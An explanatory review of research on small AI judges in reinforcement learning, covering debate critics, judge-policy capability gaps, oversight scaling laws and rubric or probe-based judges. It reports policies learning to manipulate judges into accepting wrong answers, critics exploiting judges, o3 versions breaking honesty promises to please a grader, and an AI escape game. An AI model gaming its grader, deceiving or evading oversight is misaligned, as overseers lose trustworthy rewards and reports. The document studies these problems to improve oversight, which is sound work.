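Repeated votes also offset some of the reduction in computation from using a small judge. Early in training, each verdict was about 3,000 words long, so the judge wrote about 24,000 words to score a single solution. Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges had similar computational demands, and they were given as many processors as were used to train the policy.

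To track the judge's reliability, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares its verdicts with the correct answers:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and $c$ and $d$ are the same counts for wrong solutions. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0.

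Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.61, and the average reward is about 0.72. Later in training, with 70 solutions still correct, it accepts 69 of the correct ones and 27 of the wrong ones. The reward has risen to 0.96 although the policy is no better at mathematics, and the MCC has dropped to 0.20. The change is less clear from the judge's accuracy, which falls only from 84% to 72%.

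### Training on the judge's verdicts alone

In the three runs with no help for the judge, the reward kept rising and the MCC fell steadily, while the policy's accuracy climbed to a peak of 72.6% and then declined. The peak was about 6 points above the judge's own score, so training with the small judge did improve the policy before the judge's verdicts became unreliable.

After that, the policy increasingly learned to get the judge to accept wrong answers. One form of manipulation appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. A developer without the correct answers would have seen only the rising reward, and so had no obvious reason to stop training at the peak.

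Testing on new questions would not have exposed the problem either. Kenton and colleagues found that the reward from the judge carried over to unseen questions better than the reward from correct answers did, and the difference was even clearer when they trained on a fifth of the data. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. If so, a policy could learn a habit from a few exploitable questions and apply it to all the others.

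Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to do what it believes its grader rewards, even against other people's wishes. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and gave them false beliefs about what the grader rewarded. A late version broke a promise of honesty 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

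### A critic trained alongside the policy

Kenton and colleagues' remedy is a form of debate, which researchers first proposed in 2018. After the policy writes a solution, a critic writes a short objection, and the judge reads both before voting. If the policy receives a reward of $r$, the critic receives $1-r$, so six favourable votes out of eight give the policy 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The same model acts as both policy and critic under different instructions, and each training batch is split about evenly between the two roles. The model can reason before writing in either role, but the judge sees only the finished text.

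The critic is used only in training. In a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that the developer keeps the policy's first answer at deployment and discards the rest of the exchange. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney and accept that it may lie, as long as its attacks lead to better first answers.

With the critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy reached a higher peak and remained near it.

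| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on new questions | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Correct answers | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Taking the judge alone as the baseline and correct answers as the ceiling, the performance gap recovered is

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} = \frac{2.1}{4.7} \approx 0.45$$

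Burns and colleagues instead measured the gap from the weak model's own score. With the judge's 66.7% as that baseline, training with the judge alone recovered 56% of the gap, and adding the critic raised this to about three quarters. All these figures are for the policies at their best point in training, which the researchers could identify only because they had the correct answers.

The 45% is a rough estimate. The reported intervals imply a margin of about 1.4 points either way on the critic's 2.1-point lead, so the share recovered could be between about 15% and 75%. Even this range is probably too narrow. Kenton and colleagues note that their statistics treat several attempts at the same question as independent, although all attempts at a hard question tend to fail.

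They consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak, since a developer without correct answers to check against can't choose the best moment to stop. But the runs with a critic also trained more slowly, which would postpone a decline by itself. Their learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was a quarter of the baseline's, and only half of each batch trained the policy to solve problems.

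This probably does not account for the whole effect, because accuracy with the critic levelled off about 40% of the way through training and held. Kenton and colleagues also matched policies and critics from slightly different stages of training, and found little consistent improvement in either after that point. A run with the judge alone at the lower learning rate would show how much of the stability came from the critic, but the paper does not report one.

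### Keeping the critic under control

A critic that earns its reward from the same judge can exploit that judge too. In early experiments without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every question. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the policy's accuracy then collapsed. A limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with the excess, solved the problem. Peak accuracy was similar at all three limits, although the critic occasionally dominated at 150 words.

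Kenton and colleagues think that in debate training the critic will probably exploit the judge by default unless the rules restrict the players. But the 150-word limit may leave the critic too little room to explain a subtle error. A developer would probably notice a critic that wins almost every time even without correct answers, but would find it harder to tell whether a limit is suppressing useful objections.

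Telling the critic to be honest made no lasting difference. The researchers tried instructing it to confirm correct solutions and object only to errors that mattered, and they also tried instructing it to present the strongest case against every solution. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, and it behaved the same under both sets of instructions. The reward also overrode harmful instructions. When the researchers told the policy to give convincing wrong answers, its accuracy started much lower but recovered to about the usual peak.

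The critic apparently has to learn along with the policy. In preliminary tests, using an existing model as the critic without further training gave results similar to or worse than using the judge alone. Letting the judge declare a draw did not help either.

A well-informed critic can still fail to persuade a weak judge. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic on solutions from a fixed policy, using the correct answers to calculate its reward. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. The judge's verdicts may be too inconsistent to provide a clear training signal, or the critic's arguments may too rarely change the judge's initial verdict. This could be one reason accuracy with a critic stalled below the 77.3% that correct answers made possible.

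### A weaker judge and a right of reply

The researchers also weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words, so it had little chance of solving the problems by itself. They then compared the judge alone, the judge with a critic, and a longer exchange in which the policy could also answer the critic's objection.

The weakened judge's MCC fell fastest with no help, more slowly with a critic, and most slowly with a critic and a reply. Its policies were more accurate when its MCC fell more slowly. With the reply, its policy was almost as accurate as the one the standard judge had trained with only a critic. The weakened judge was less reliable throughout, but the judges' MCCs fell at a similar rate in these two setups, which suggests that the speed of decline may matter more than the starting level. A reply had not helped the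 standard judge, probably because one objection was already enough to keep its verdicts stable.

With the weakened judge, many of the critic's objections were false, and the policy's replies relied more on pressure than on mathematics. Yet the policy's first solutions improved. In another test, Kenton and colleagues told both players to mislead the weakened judge. Its verdicts became worse, but the policy still reached roughly the same peak accuracy. The researchers suspect that solving the problem correctly was the easiest way to win.

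This helps explain why debate can work as a training method without producing good debates. If every solution will be attacked, being correct helps the policy earn reward, even if the judge also accepts some bad objections. There must be a limit to how many it can accept, because the policy would learn nothing from a judge that rejected every solution.

### Comparing two solutions

The study also tested pairwise comparison, which most preference training relies on. The judge saw two solutions to the same question and picked the better one. The winner received a reward of 1 and the loser 0. The policy learned to exploit the judge faster in this setup than when the judge scored one solution at a time, although Kenton and colleagues had hoped that putting a correct solution next to a wrong one would make the error easier to see.

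They attribute this to the judge's preference for features other than correctness. The problem is worse because the two solutions in a pair are often both right or both wrong. If 70% of solutions are correct and the two attempts are independent, both will be right in 49% of pairs and both wrong in 9%, so correctness can't decide the winner in 58% of pairs. The true share is probably higher, because attempts at the same question tend to succeed or fail together. In these pairs, the judge has to choose on some other basis, and one solution earns the full reward even if both are wrong. The policy then learns whatever the judge favors.

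This experiment was preliminary and had no separate validation set, but its result agrees with Lee and colleagues' success in scoring single responses with a small judge. The result applies most strongly to tasks with right and wrong answers. Two stories can be equally competent and still differ in ways that matter to readers, so a forced choice between them may provide more information than scoring each one separately.

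Another format change, asking the policy to set out its solution in short numbered steps, also failed. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than in the baseline, although the steps should have made the judge's work easier.

### When a critic's opinion helps the judge

A critic helps only some weak judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) measured how well weaker judges could label stronger models' answers as right or wrong. They did not train any policy. Their critic came from the same stronger model and, unlike Google DeepMind's critic, could agree with an answer as well as attack it.

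The original experiments used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. An update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics. The table reports macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that approved every answer in the Opus pairing would be right about 61% of the time but have a macro-F1 of 0.38.

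| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Answer alone | Answer and one critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.71 |
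| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The critique clearly improved the judge's labels in four of the eight cases. Elasky and colleagues count five, because they mainly compare against a judge that also reads the stronger model's extended defence of its answer. In mathematics, that defence lowered gpt-oss-20b's score to 0.68. The full debate brought it back up to 0.75, no better than the judge's score on the answer alone. The answer-only score is the more relevant comparison for a developer choosing how to set a reward.

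A commenter on the update objected that macro-F1 favours judges that split their verdicts evenly. Elasky and colleagues replied by reporting balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's success rates on correct and wrong answers. The gains remained, at 13 to 14 points both on the logic puzzles and for the larger Qwen pairing on code.

The researchers infer two conditions for a useful critic from the original five pairings. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic writes. In the pairings that benefited, the judge did its own checking in 78–100% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. In the two that did not benefit, the judge checked less often once it had a critic. For gpt-oss-20b, the rate fell from 67–82% to 16–31%. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the five cases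 can't show whether meeting only one would be enough.

Where the critic helped, it lowered the rate at which the judge approved wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed how often the judge rejected correct ones. Reducing wrongful approvals is more valuable in training because approving a wrong answer teaches the policy to repeat it.

Much of the improvement may come from judges copying a better-informed critic. On the programming problems, Qwen3.5-35B's recall, a measure of how many answers it labelled correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. The questions the critic gets wrong are probably harder, which accounts for some of the drop. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge often just approved the critic's opinion.

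Copying the critic would be much less useful in Kenton and colleagues' training. By the end, their critic objected to nearly every answer, so an objection was weak evidence that the answer was wrong, and the judge had to assess what the objection contained. Neither study found that replies helped a judge of normal strength. In Elasky and colleagues' successful pairings, adding replies left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged.

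### From mathematics to taste and value

Small judges also become less reliable outside mathematics. Liu and colleagues found that rewards stopped tracking quality on general instructions, and Raychev and colleagues found the same on stories. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect strong optimisation to find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however capable. The evidence that a critic can prevent this is much narrower, because Kenton and colleagues tested the critic only on problems with a definite final answer.

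If a critic objects to a line of working in mathematics, the judge can redo the calculation. If a critic calls the ending of a story sentimental, the judge has nothing comparable to check, and a reader may like the ending for that very reason. On a question of values, two reasonable people may agree on every fact and still prefer different answers. In either case, a persuasive objection could move the judge towards the critic's standard without correcting any error.

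Even on factual questions, the benefit depends on whether the judge can check the claims. In the 19 published comparisons collected in *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026), critics helped where they could test an answer against objective evidence, often by 8 to 16 percentage points. The effects were mixed or negative where checking required subjective judgement. Some tasks in this second group have correct answers, such as medical reasoning without access to the right answer, so matters of taste may be even harder to judge.

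The evidence on debate is more encouraging for human judges than for AI judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had judges assess claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The starting figure was low partly because the researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Combining the verdicts of several AI judges did not reliably help.

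*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a more favourable result for AI judges. On disputed claims about COVID-19, AI judges with personas modelled on people's beliefs were 78.5% accurate, compared with 69.8% for AI judges without personas and 70.1% for humans. Those claims also had correct answers, and neither study trained a policy on the judges' verdicts.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest testing debate on open-ended tasks by training with small models and using a more powerful judge as a stand-in for the truth. This is risky, because Liu and colleagues' much larger gold evaluator gave high scores to useless refusals. People would need to read at least some of the responses. Alternatively, as in *RLAC* (2025), the critic can name one requirement that a response probably fails, and a separate checker can test it. That gives the judge a narrower question, but somebody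 still has to decide which requirements make a story or a piece of advice good.

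## Whether the judge's skill or its distance from the policy matters more

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite became a less reliable judge as training went on, and there are two accounts of why. The gap account says that problems arise when the policy becomes more capable than the judge, because it can then make mistakes that the judge cannot detect. Kenton and colleagues take this view, writing that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". The judge account says that what matters is the judge's own error rate, so a judge that accepts many wrong answers will mislead a weak policy as readily as a strong one.

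If the judge's skill matters more, a developer can find one good small annotator and keep using it as policies grow. But if the judge's distance from the policy matters more, the developer will need a better annotator each time the policy improves.

Most experiments cannot separate the effect of the judge's skill from that of its distance from the policy, because using a weaker judge raises the error rate and increases the distance at the same time. Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge lost reliability faster than the standard one, as expected whether skill or distance matters more.

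### Reward-model size and policy size

Early evidence favoured the judge account. Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold evaluator in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). It labelled 100,000 pairs of a policy's responses, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies against the smaller models and tracked both scores. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score peaked and then fell.

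For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

Here $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, $\alpha$ sets the early gain, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the gold score reaches 1.36 at a distance of 2.7 and then declines. With $\beta$ at 0.4, it reaches 1.79 at a distance of 4.5. Larger reward models had a lower $\beta$ and nearly the same $\alpha$, so the policy could train for longer and reached a higher gold score.

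Policy size made little difference to how far the policy exploited the reward model, measured by the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same distance from their starting points. The reward model in this test had 12 million parameters, a hundredth of the smaller policy's size and a five-hundredth of the larger one's. Gao and colleagues saw similar results with a 3-billion-parameter reward model, which was larger than one policy and smaller than the other, so a difference should have appeared if being larger than the reward model were decisive.

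Two policy sizes are not many, though, and Gao and colleagues warn that more capable models may manipulate a reward model in ways that theirs could not. A result from Raychev and colleagues may also point the other way, since their largest policy began to decline earliest under the same reasoning judge.

### A model of oversight based on the gap

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) treats oversight as a game in which a Houdini tries to get past a Guard. Each language model has two Elo ratings per game, $E_G$ as the Guard and $E_H$ as the Houdini. The difference between the Guard's $E_G$ and the Houdini's $E_H$ determines each side's chance of winning, as with the Elo ratings of the story-writing policies.

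The researchers then relate these ratings to the model's general ability, $g$, for which they use its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. A model below some minimum ability cannot play the game properly, so its rating in the game is flat. Above that point the rating rises in a straight line, until the model plays as well as the game allows and the rating levels off again. On the sloping part,

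$$E_H - E_G = c + m_H\, g_H - m_G\, g_G$$

where $m_H$ and $m_G$ are the slopes for the two roles and $c$ is a constant that depends on the game.

If the slopes are equal, only the difference between the two models' abilities matters, as the gap account holds. If $m_H$ is zero, a more capable Houdini has no advantage and only the Guard's ability matters, as the judge account holds. The measured slopes show which account fits a particular game.

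The slopes varied widely between tasks. In debates over factual questions and in a simulated attempt by an AI to escape its developer, the Houdini's rating hardly changed with general ability while the Guard's rose. In Mafia, a party game about hidden identities, both rose, and the Guard's rose faster. The Houdini's rating rose much faster than the Guard's only when the Houdini had to hide unwanted behaviour in a program. Even there, more capable models gained mainly because more of their programs worked, and the unwanted behaviour in their working programs was no harder to detect.

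For a Houdini 400 points above the Guard in general ability, Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the programming game and 9.4% in the escape scenario. These estimates assume the developer can bridge the gap with a chain of intermediate models. The debate figure is close to chance, because a judge that guessed would be right half the time. The models were prompted rather than trained to play the games, so no Houdini had thousands of attempts to learn one Guard's weaknesses.

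### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested the two accounts directly by training two policies against overlapping sets of judges, so that some pairings had different judges with a similar lead over the policy. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% and 61% of school mathematics problems in a test set before reinforcement learning. The eight judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Each judge read a problem and a solution, without the correct answer, and was asked whether the solution's final answer was correct. The reward was based on the probabilities the judge gave to "Yes" and "No".

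Before training, Wang set a threshold for each pairing so that the judge accepted 80% of the policy's correct answers, then tracked how many wrong answers passed the same threshold. Since the judges started from different levels, Wang also calculated a fooled fraction:

$$h = \frac{F - F_0}{1 - F_0}$$

Here $F_0$ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted at the start, and $F$ is the share it accepts now. A judge whose acceptance rate for wrong answers rises from 27% to 86% has a fooled fraction of 0.81. The table also gives each judge's AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

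| Judge | Policy | Judge's size relative to policy | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted at start | Same, steps 101–150 | Steps until $h$ reached 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 3.1 | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 1.0 | 0.68 | 56% | 98% | 21 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 6.3 | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 26 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 2.0 | 0.81 | 36% | 78% | 37 |
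| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 15.5 | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | about 192 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 4.9 | 0.87 | 22% | 54% | 90 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5B | 6.6 | 0.76 | 45% | 91% | 39 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5B | 2.1 | 0.70 | 54% | 91% | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 16.4 | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 44 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.5B | 3.0 | 0.76 | 43% | 99% | 19 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.5B | 14.9 | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 25 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.39 | 0.70 | 55% | 99% | 30 |

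The step counts are averages over two to four runs. The 192 figure is a statistical estimate because three of the four runs in that pairing ended before $h$ reached 0.5.

No pairing raised the policy's mean accuracy on held-out problems by more than four percentage points at any stage of training. Accuracy collapsed under the weakest judges. The smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2% with OLMo 2 1B as its judge and to 9% with Qwen2.5 1.5B. With Qwen2.5 7B, both policies finished about where they had started.

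Wang also trained both policies with the correct answers as the reward. This raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judges were the reason it failed to improve when they supplied the reward. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error, so its training may have been too short to improve it much with any reward. Kenton and colleagues' policy, by contrast, improved by several points before it declined.

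The answers that the policies wrote during training would have misled a developer. With Qwen2.5 3B as the judge, the larger policy's accuracy on randomly sampled answers rose by 23 points in 50 steps, but the accuracy of its most probable answers rose by only 3.5 points, which could be chance. Training had mostly made the policy more consistent in giving answers it already favoured.

### How far and how fast the judges failed

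Judge quality predicted the final level of error fairly well. Across the twelve pairings, the correlation between a judge's AUC and its fooled fraction late in training was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The correlation between the fooled fraction and the gap in skill was −0.30, and its interval included zero. Within each model family, the larger judge was fooled less, but size was a poor guide across families. Judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended with fooled fractions of 0.37 (Qwen2.5), 0.67 (Llama) and 0.85 (OLMo 2) when they graded the smaller policy.

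To test the speed of the decline, Wang chose two comparisons before running all of their pairings. In the first, Qwen2.5 3B judged the smaller policy and was 6.3 times its size, while Qwen2.5 7B judged the larger policy and was 4.9 times its size. Under the gap account, the 3B judge should last at least as long as the 7B judge, but its fooled fraction reached 0.5 after 26 steps, 3.5 times sooner than the 7B judge's, which took 90. In the second comparison, a judge 3.1 times its policy's size failed 1.9 times sooner than a judge twice its policy's size.

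Comparing single rows of the table suggests the same conclusion. Replacing the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge with the 7-billion one delayed the halfway mark from 26 steps to about 192 for the smaller policy, and from 37 to 90 for the larger. Tripling the policy's size delayed the halfway mark under the 3-billion judge but brought it forward under the 7-billion one. With a lower threshold of 0.3, the two policies took almost equally long to fool the 7-billion judge, at 49 and 45 steps.

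These results count against the simplest version of the gap account, but twelve pairings are too few to settle the matter. Speed had a correlation of 0.51 with AUC and 0.15 with the gap, and either true correlation could be zero. AUC and the gap are also hard to separate statistically, because Wang's measure of the gap is a rescaled AUC plus one constant for each policy. With only two policies, it adds little information to AUC.

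In eleven of the twelve pairings, the judge was at least as large as the policy. Someone who thinks the judge's distance from the policy matters more could accept all the results from those eleven and still expect a sharper decline once a policy overtakes its judge.

### A judge smaller than its policy

Only Qwen3 0.6B, at 0.39 times the size of the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, comes close to that situation. It can be compared with Qwen2.5 1.5B, which judged the same policy and had a slightly lower AUC. The smaller judge took 18 steps to reach a fooled fraction of 0.3, against 17 for the larger one, and 30 steps to reach 0.5, against 21. It should have failed sooner if being smaller than the policy were harmful in itself. Both judges ended up accepting nearly every wrong answer.

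Wang found no effect of the gap here, but had said in advance that this pairing could not show which account was right. The judge was smaller than the policy but nearly as skilled, since it could solve 58.5% of the problems itself, compared with the policy's 61%. It also came from a newer model family. Family may matter as much as AUC, because Llama 3.2 3B had almost the same AUC on this policy's answers but took 46 steps to reach the halfway mark.

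All these models are very small by current standards, the only task was school mathematics, and the judges answered without reasoning first. No study with a crossed design has yet paired a large policy with a much less capable judge.

### The policy's part in the judge's error rate

The judge account assumes that a judge has an error rate of its own. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what should happen if it does. Their theory depends on one quantity:

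$$J = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{correct}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong})$$

If the judge's errors are random, training improves the policy whenever $J$ is positive, and a small positive $J$ only slows the improvement. If $J$ is negative, the policy gets worse until it is always wrong.

At Wang's thresholds, every judge started with a positive $J$, from about 0.25 to 0.64, so the theory would predict slow progress in all twelve pairings. The comparison is loose because Wang's reward was a graded score and not a simple verdict, but the reason for the failure is clear enough. The judges' errors were not random, and the policies moved towards the wrong answers that their judges accepted. Once a judge accepts 99% of wrong answers, $J$ cannot exceed 0.01.

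A judge's error rate can also depend on the policy before any training takes place. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models judged one another's solutions. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a more capable model whose wrong solutions were more coherent and had fewer obvious slips. Qwen3-32B has less than half the judge's parameters, so a policy can be more skilled than its judge while being much smaller. A better judge did not help much either, as GPT-4o's advantage over a 7-billion-parameter judge shrank when the solutions came from stronger models.

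Wang's table shows a milder version of this effect. All four judges that graded both policies had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers, so part of the gap appears even in AUC, the measure that supports the judge account.

According to two further studies, the outcome depends on both the judge and the policy. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiplied how often a judge accepted each kind of error by how often the policy made it. The highest product identified the error that the policy exploited first in all 12 runs, while the judge's acceptance rate alone identified it in 6. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that whether a policy can learn to reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

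A developer can therefore keep using a small annotator with a larger policy, but can't rely on the error rate measured on the previous policy and needs to test the annotator on the new policy's own responses. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on other models' responses but low accuracy on the policy's own trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. The test is inexpensive, but how well it predicts failures is uncertain. When Wang tried three new judges, ranking them by their AUC before training correctly predicted the order of how badly they later failed, but a random ranking would be right one time in six.

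## Small judges that check one criterion at a time

A developer can also try to make a small judge more reliable by asking it easier questions. To decide which of two answers to a medical question is better, a judge has to work out what a good answer needs, look for those things in both answers, and decide how much each omission matters. A rubric is a list of criteria, usually specific to one prompt, that settles in advance what a good answer needs and how much each omission matters. The judge only has to say whether a response meets each criterion. A model that could not diagnose a patient may still be able to tell whether an answer recommends a blood test.

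Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn the verdicts into a reward by taking a weighted average:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if response $y$ to prompt $x$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. One question in their data asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene. Three of its criteria are that the response names ethanol (weight 5), explains this by the polarity of the two solvents (weight 5) and adds further detail (weight 2). On these three criteria, a response that names ethanol and adds detail but ignores polarity gets (5 + 0 + 2)/12, or 0.58. One that names ethanol and explains polarity but adds no detail gets 10/12, or 0.83. A judge can also give each criterion a probability instead of a 1 or 0. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8 would give a reward of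 0.63.

The policy usually trains on these rewards with GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt. Partial credit helps because the policy learns nothing from a group of responses that all get the same reward.

### What a rubric does for a small judge

Gunjal and colleagues had judges of several sizes score pairs of medical answers, one of which had deliberately been made worse than the other. Rubrics made every judge more accurate, and the smallest judges gained most. They also used judges to train policies with 7 billion parameters. With a Qwen judge of the same size, the rubric raised the policy's score by 0.047 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. Scores are fractions of the available marks. Across all the judges they tried, policies scored 0.250 to 0.279 with rubrics and 0.220 to 0.254 without. Rubrics generally helped,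 but the spread between judges shrank only from 0.034 to 0.029.

In the accuracy test, the judges read the whole rubric and gave one score from 1 to 10. In the main training runs, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this method worked somewhat better overall than adding up separate verdicts. Much of the benefit may therefore come from telling the judge what to look for, whether or not it checks the criteria one by one. Separate checks have the practical advantage that each needs only a yes or a no, which a developer can extract from a model without having it write anything.

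### Reading a verdict from hidden states

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared three ways to get a verdict from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They had the model write its verdict, compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" as the next word, or used a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state.

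As a language model processes a text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Xie and colleagues give the model a question, a response and one criterion, and ask whether the response satisfies the criterion. They then take the hidden state $h$ of the last token at one layer, which can reflect everything before it, and calculate

$$p = \sigma(u \cdot h + b)$$

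where $p$ is the probability that the response meets the criterion. Training sets only the weights $u$ and the constant $b$, and leaves the language model itself unchanged. GPT-4o supplied the correct verdicts for this training, so the probe learns to predict what GPT-4o would say.

The table shows how well each method matched GPT-4o on science questions that the probes had not seen, measured by macro-F1.

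| Judge's parameters | Written verdict | "Yes" and "No" probabilities | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| 4 billion | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

When the 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote its verdicts, it was usually too lenient when it erred. It wrongly passed a criterion in 34% of decisions and wrongly failed one in 4%, compared with 7% and 9% for the probe. For example, one criterion required an answer to say that stars get their energy by fusing hydrogen into helium and to explain that mass turns into energy. One answer included only the first point. The probe failed it, but the model passed it in its written verdict, apparently because the answer was on the right topic.

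The probe had the advantage of training on GPT-4o's verdicts. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.7-billion-parameter model on the same labels to write verdicts, its macro-F1 rose from 0.443 to 0.708, closing about two thirds of the gap to the probe. On a second dataset, where every rubric had six criteria in a fixed format, the fine-tuned model's written verdicts were 90.2% accurate, against 87.5% for the probe. So the small model's weakness lay partly in how it expressed its verdicts, which fine-tuning can also improve.

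### A policy trained with a probe

Xie and colleagues then used the probes as judges while training a 4-billion-parameter policy, Qwen3-4B-Base. They fitted the 1.7-billion probe on only 500 responses, which cost about $2.43 to label with GPT-4o. For comparison, they trained the same policy with an 8-billion-parameter judge instructed to write a verdict on each criterion without explanation. GPT-4o scored the trained policies on 100 science questions.

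| Judge | Judge's size relative to policy | Policy's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.232 | 0.170–0.301 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.15 | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.43 | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
| 4B probe | 1 | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
| 8B probe | 2 | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |
| 8B written verdicts | 2 | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |

A judge less than half the policy's size did at least about as well as one twice the policy's size. The data do not show that it did better, because the intervals for 0.643 and 0.594 overlap heavily and each judge trained only one policy. The comparison also favours the probe, which learned from the same model that scored the results, while the 8-billion-parameter judge did not. Xie and colleagues also did not test the 8-billion-parameter judge with reasoning, which helps some judges and harms others.

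The saving in judge time is much clearer. The probe used 2.3 hours and the 8-billion-parameter judge used 25, about 10.7 times as long, although the larger model has only 4.7 times as many parameters. Most of the remaining difference is probably because the probe doesn't generate text. The whole training run became only about a fifth shorter, from 11.2 hours to 8.9, because judging ran in parallel and the policy still had to generate its responses.

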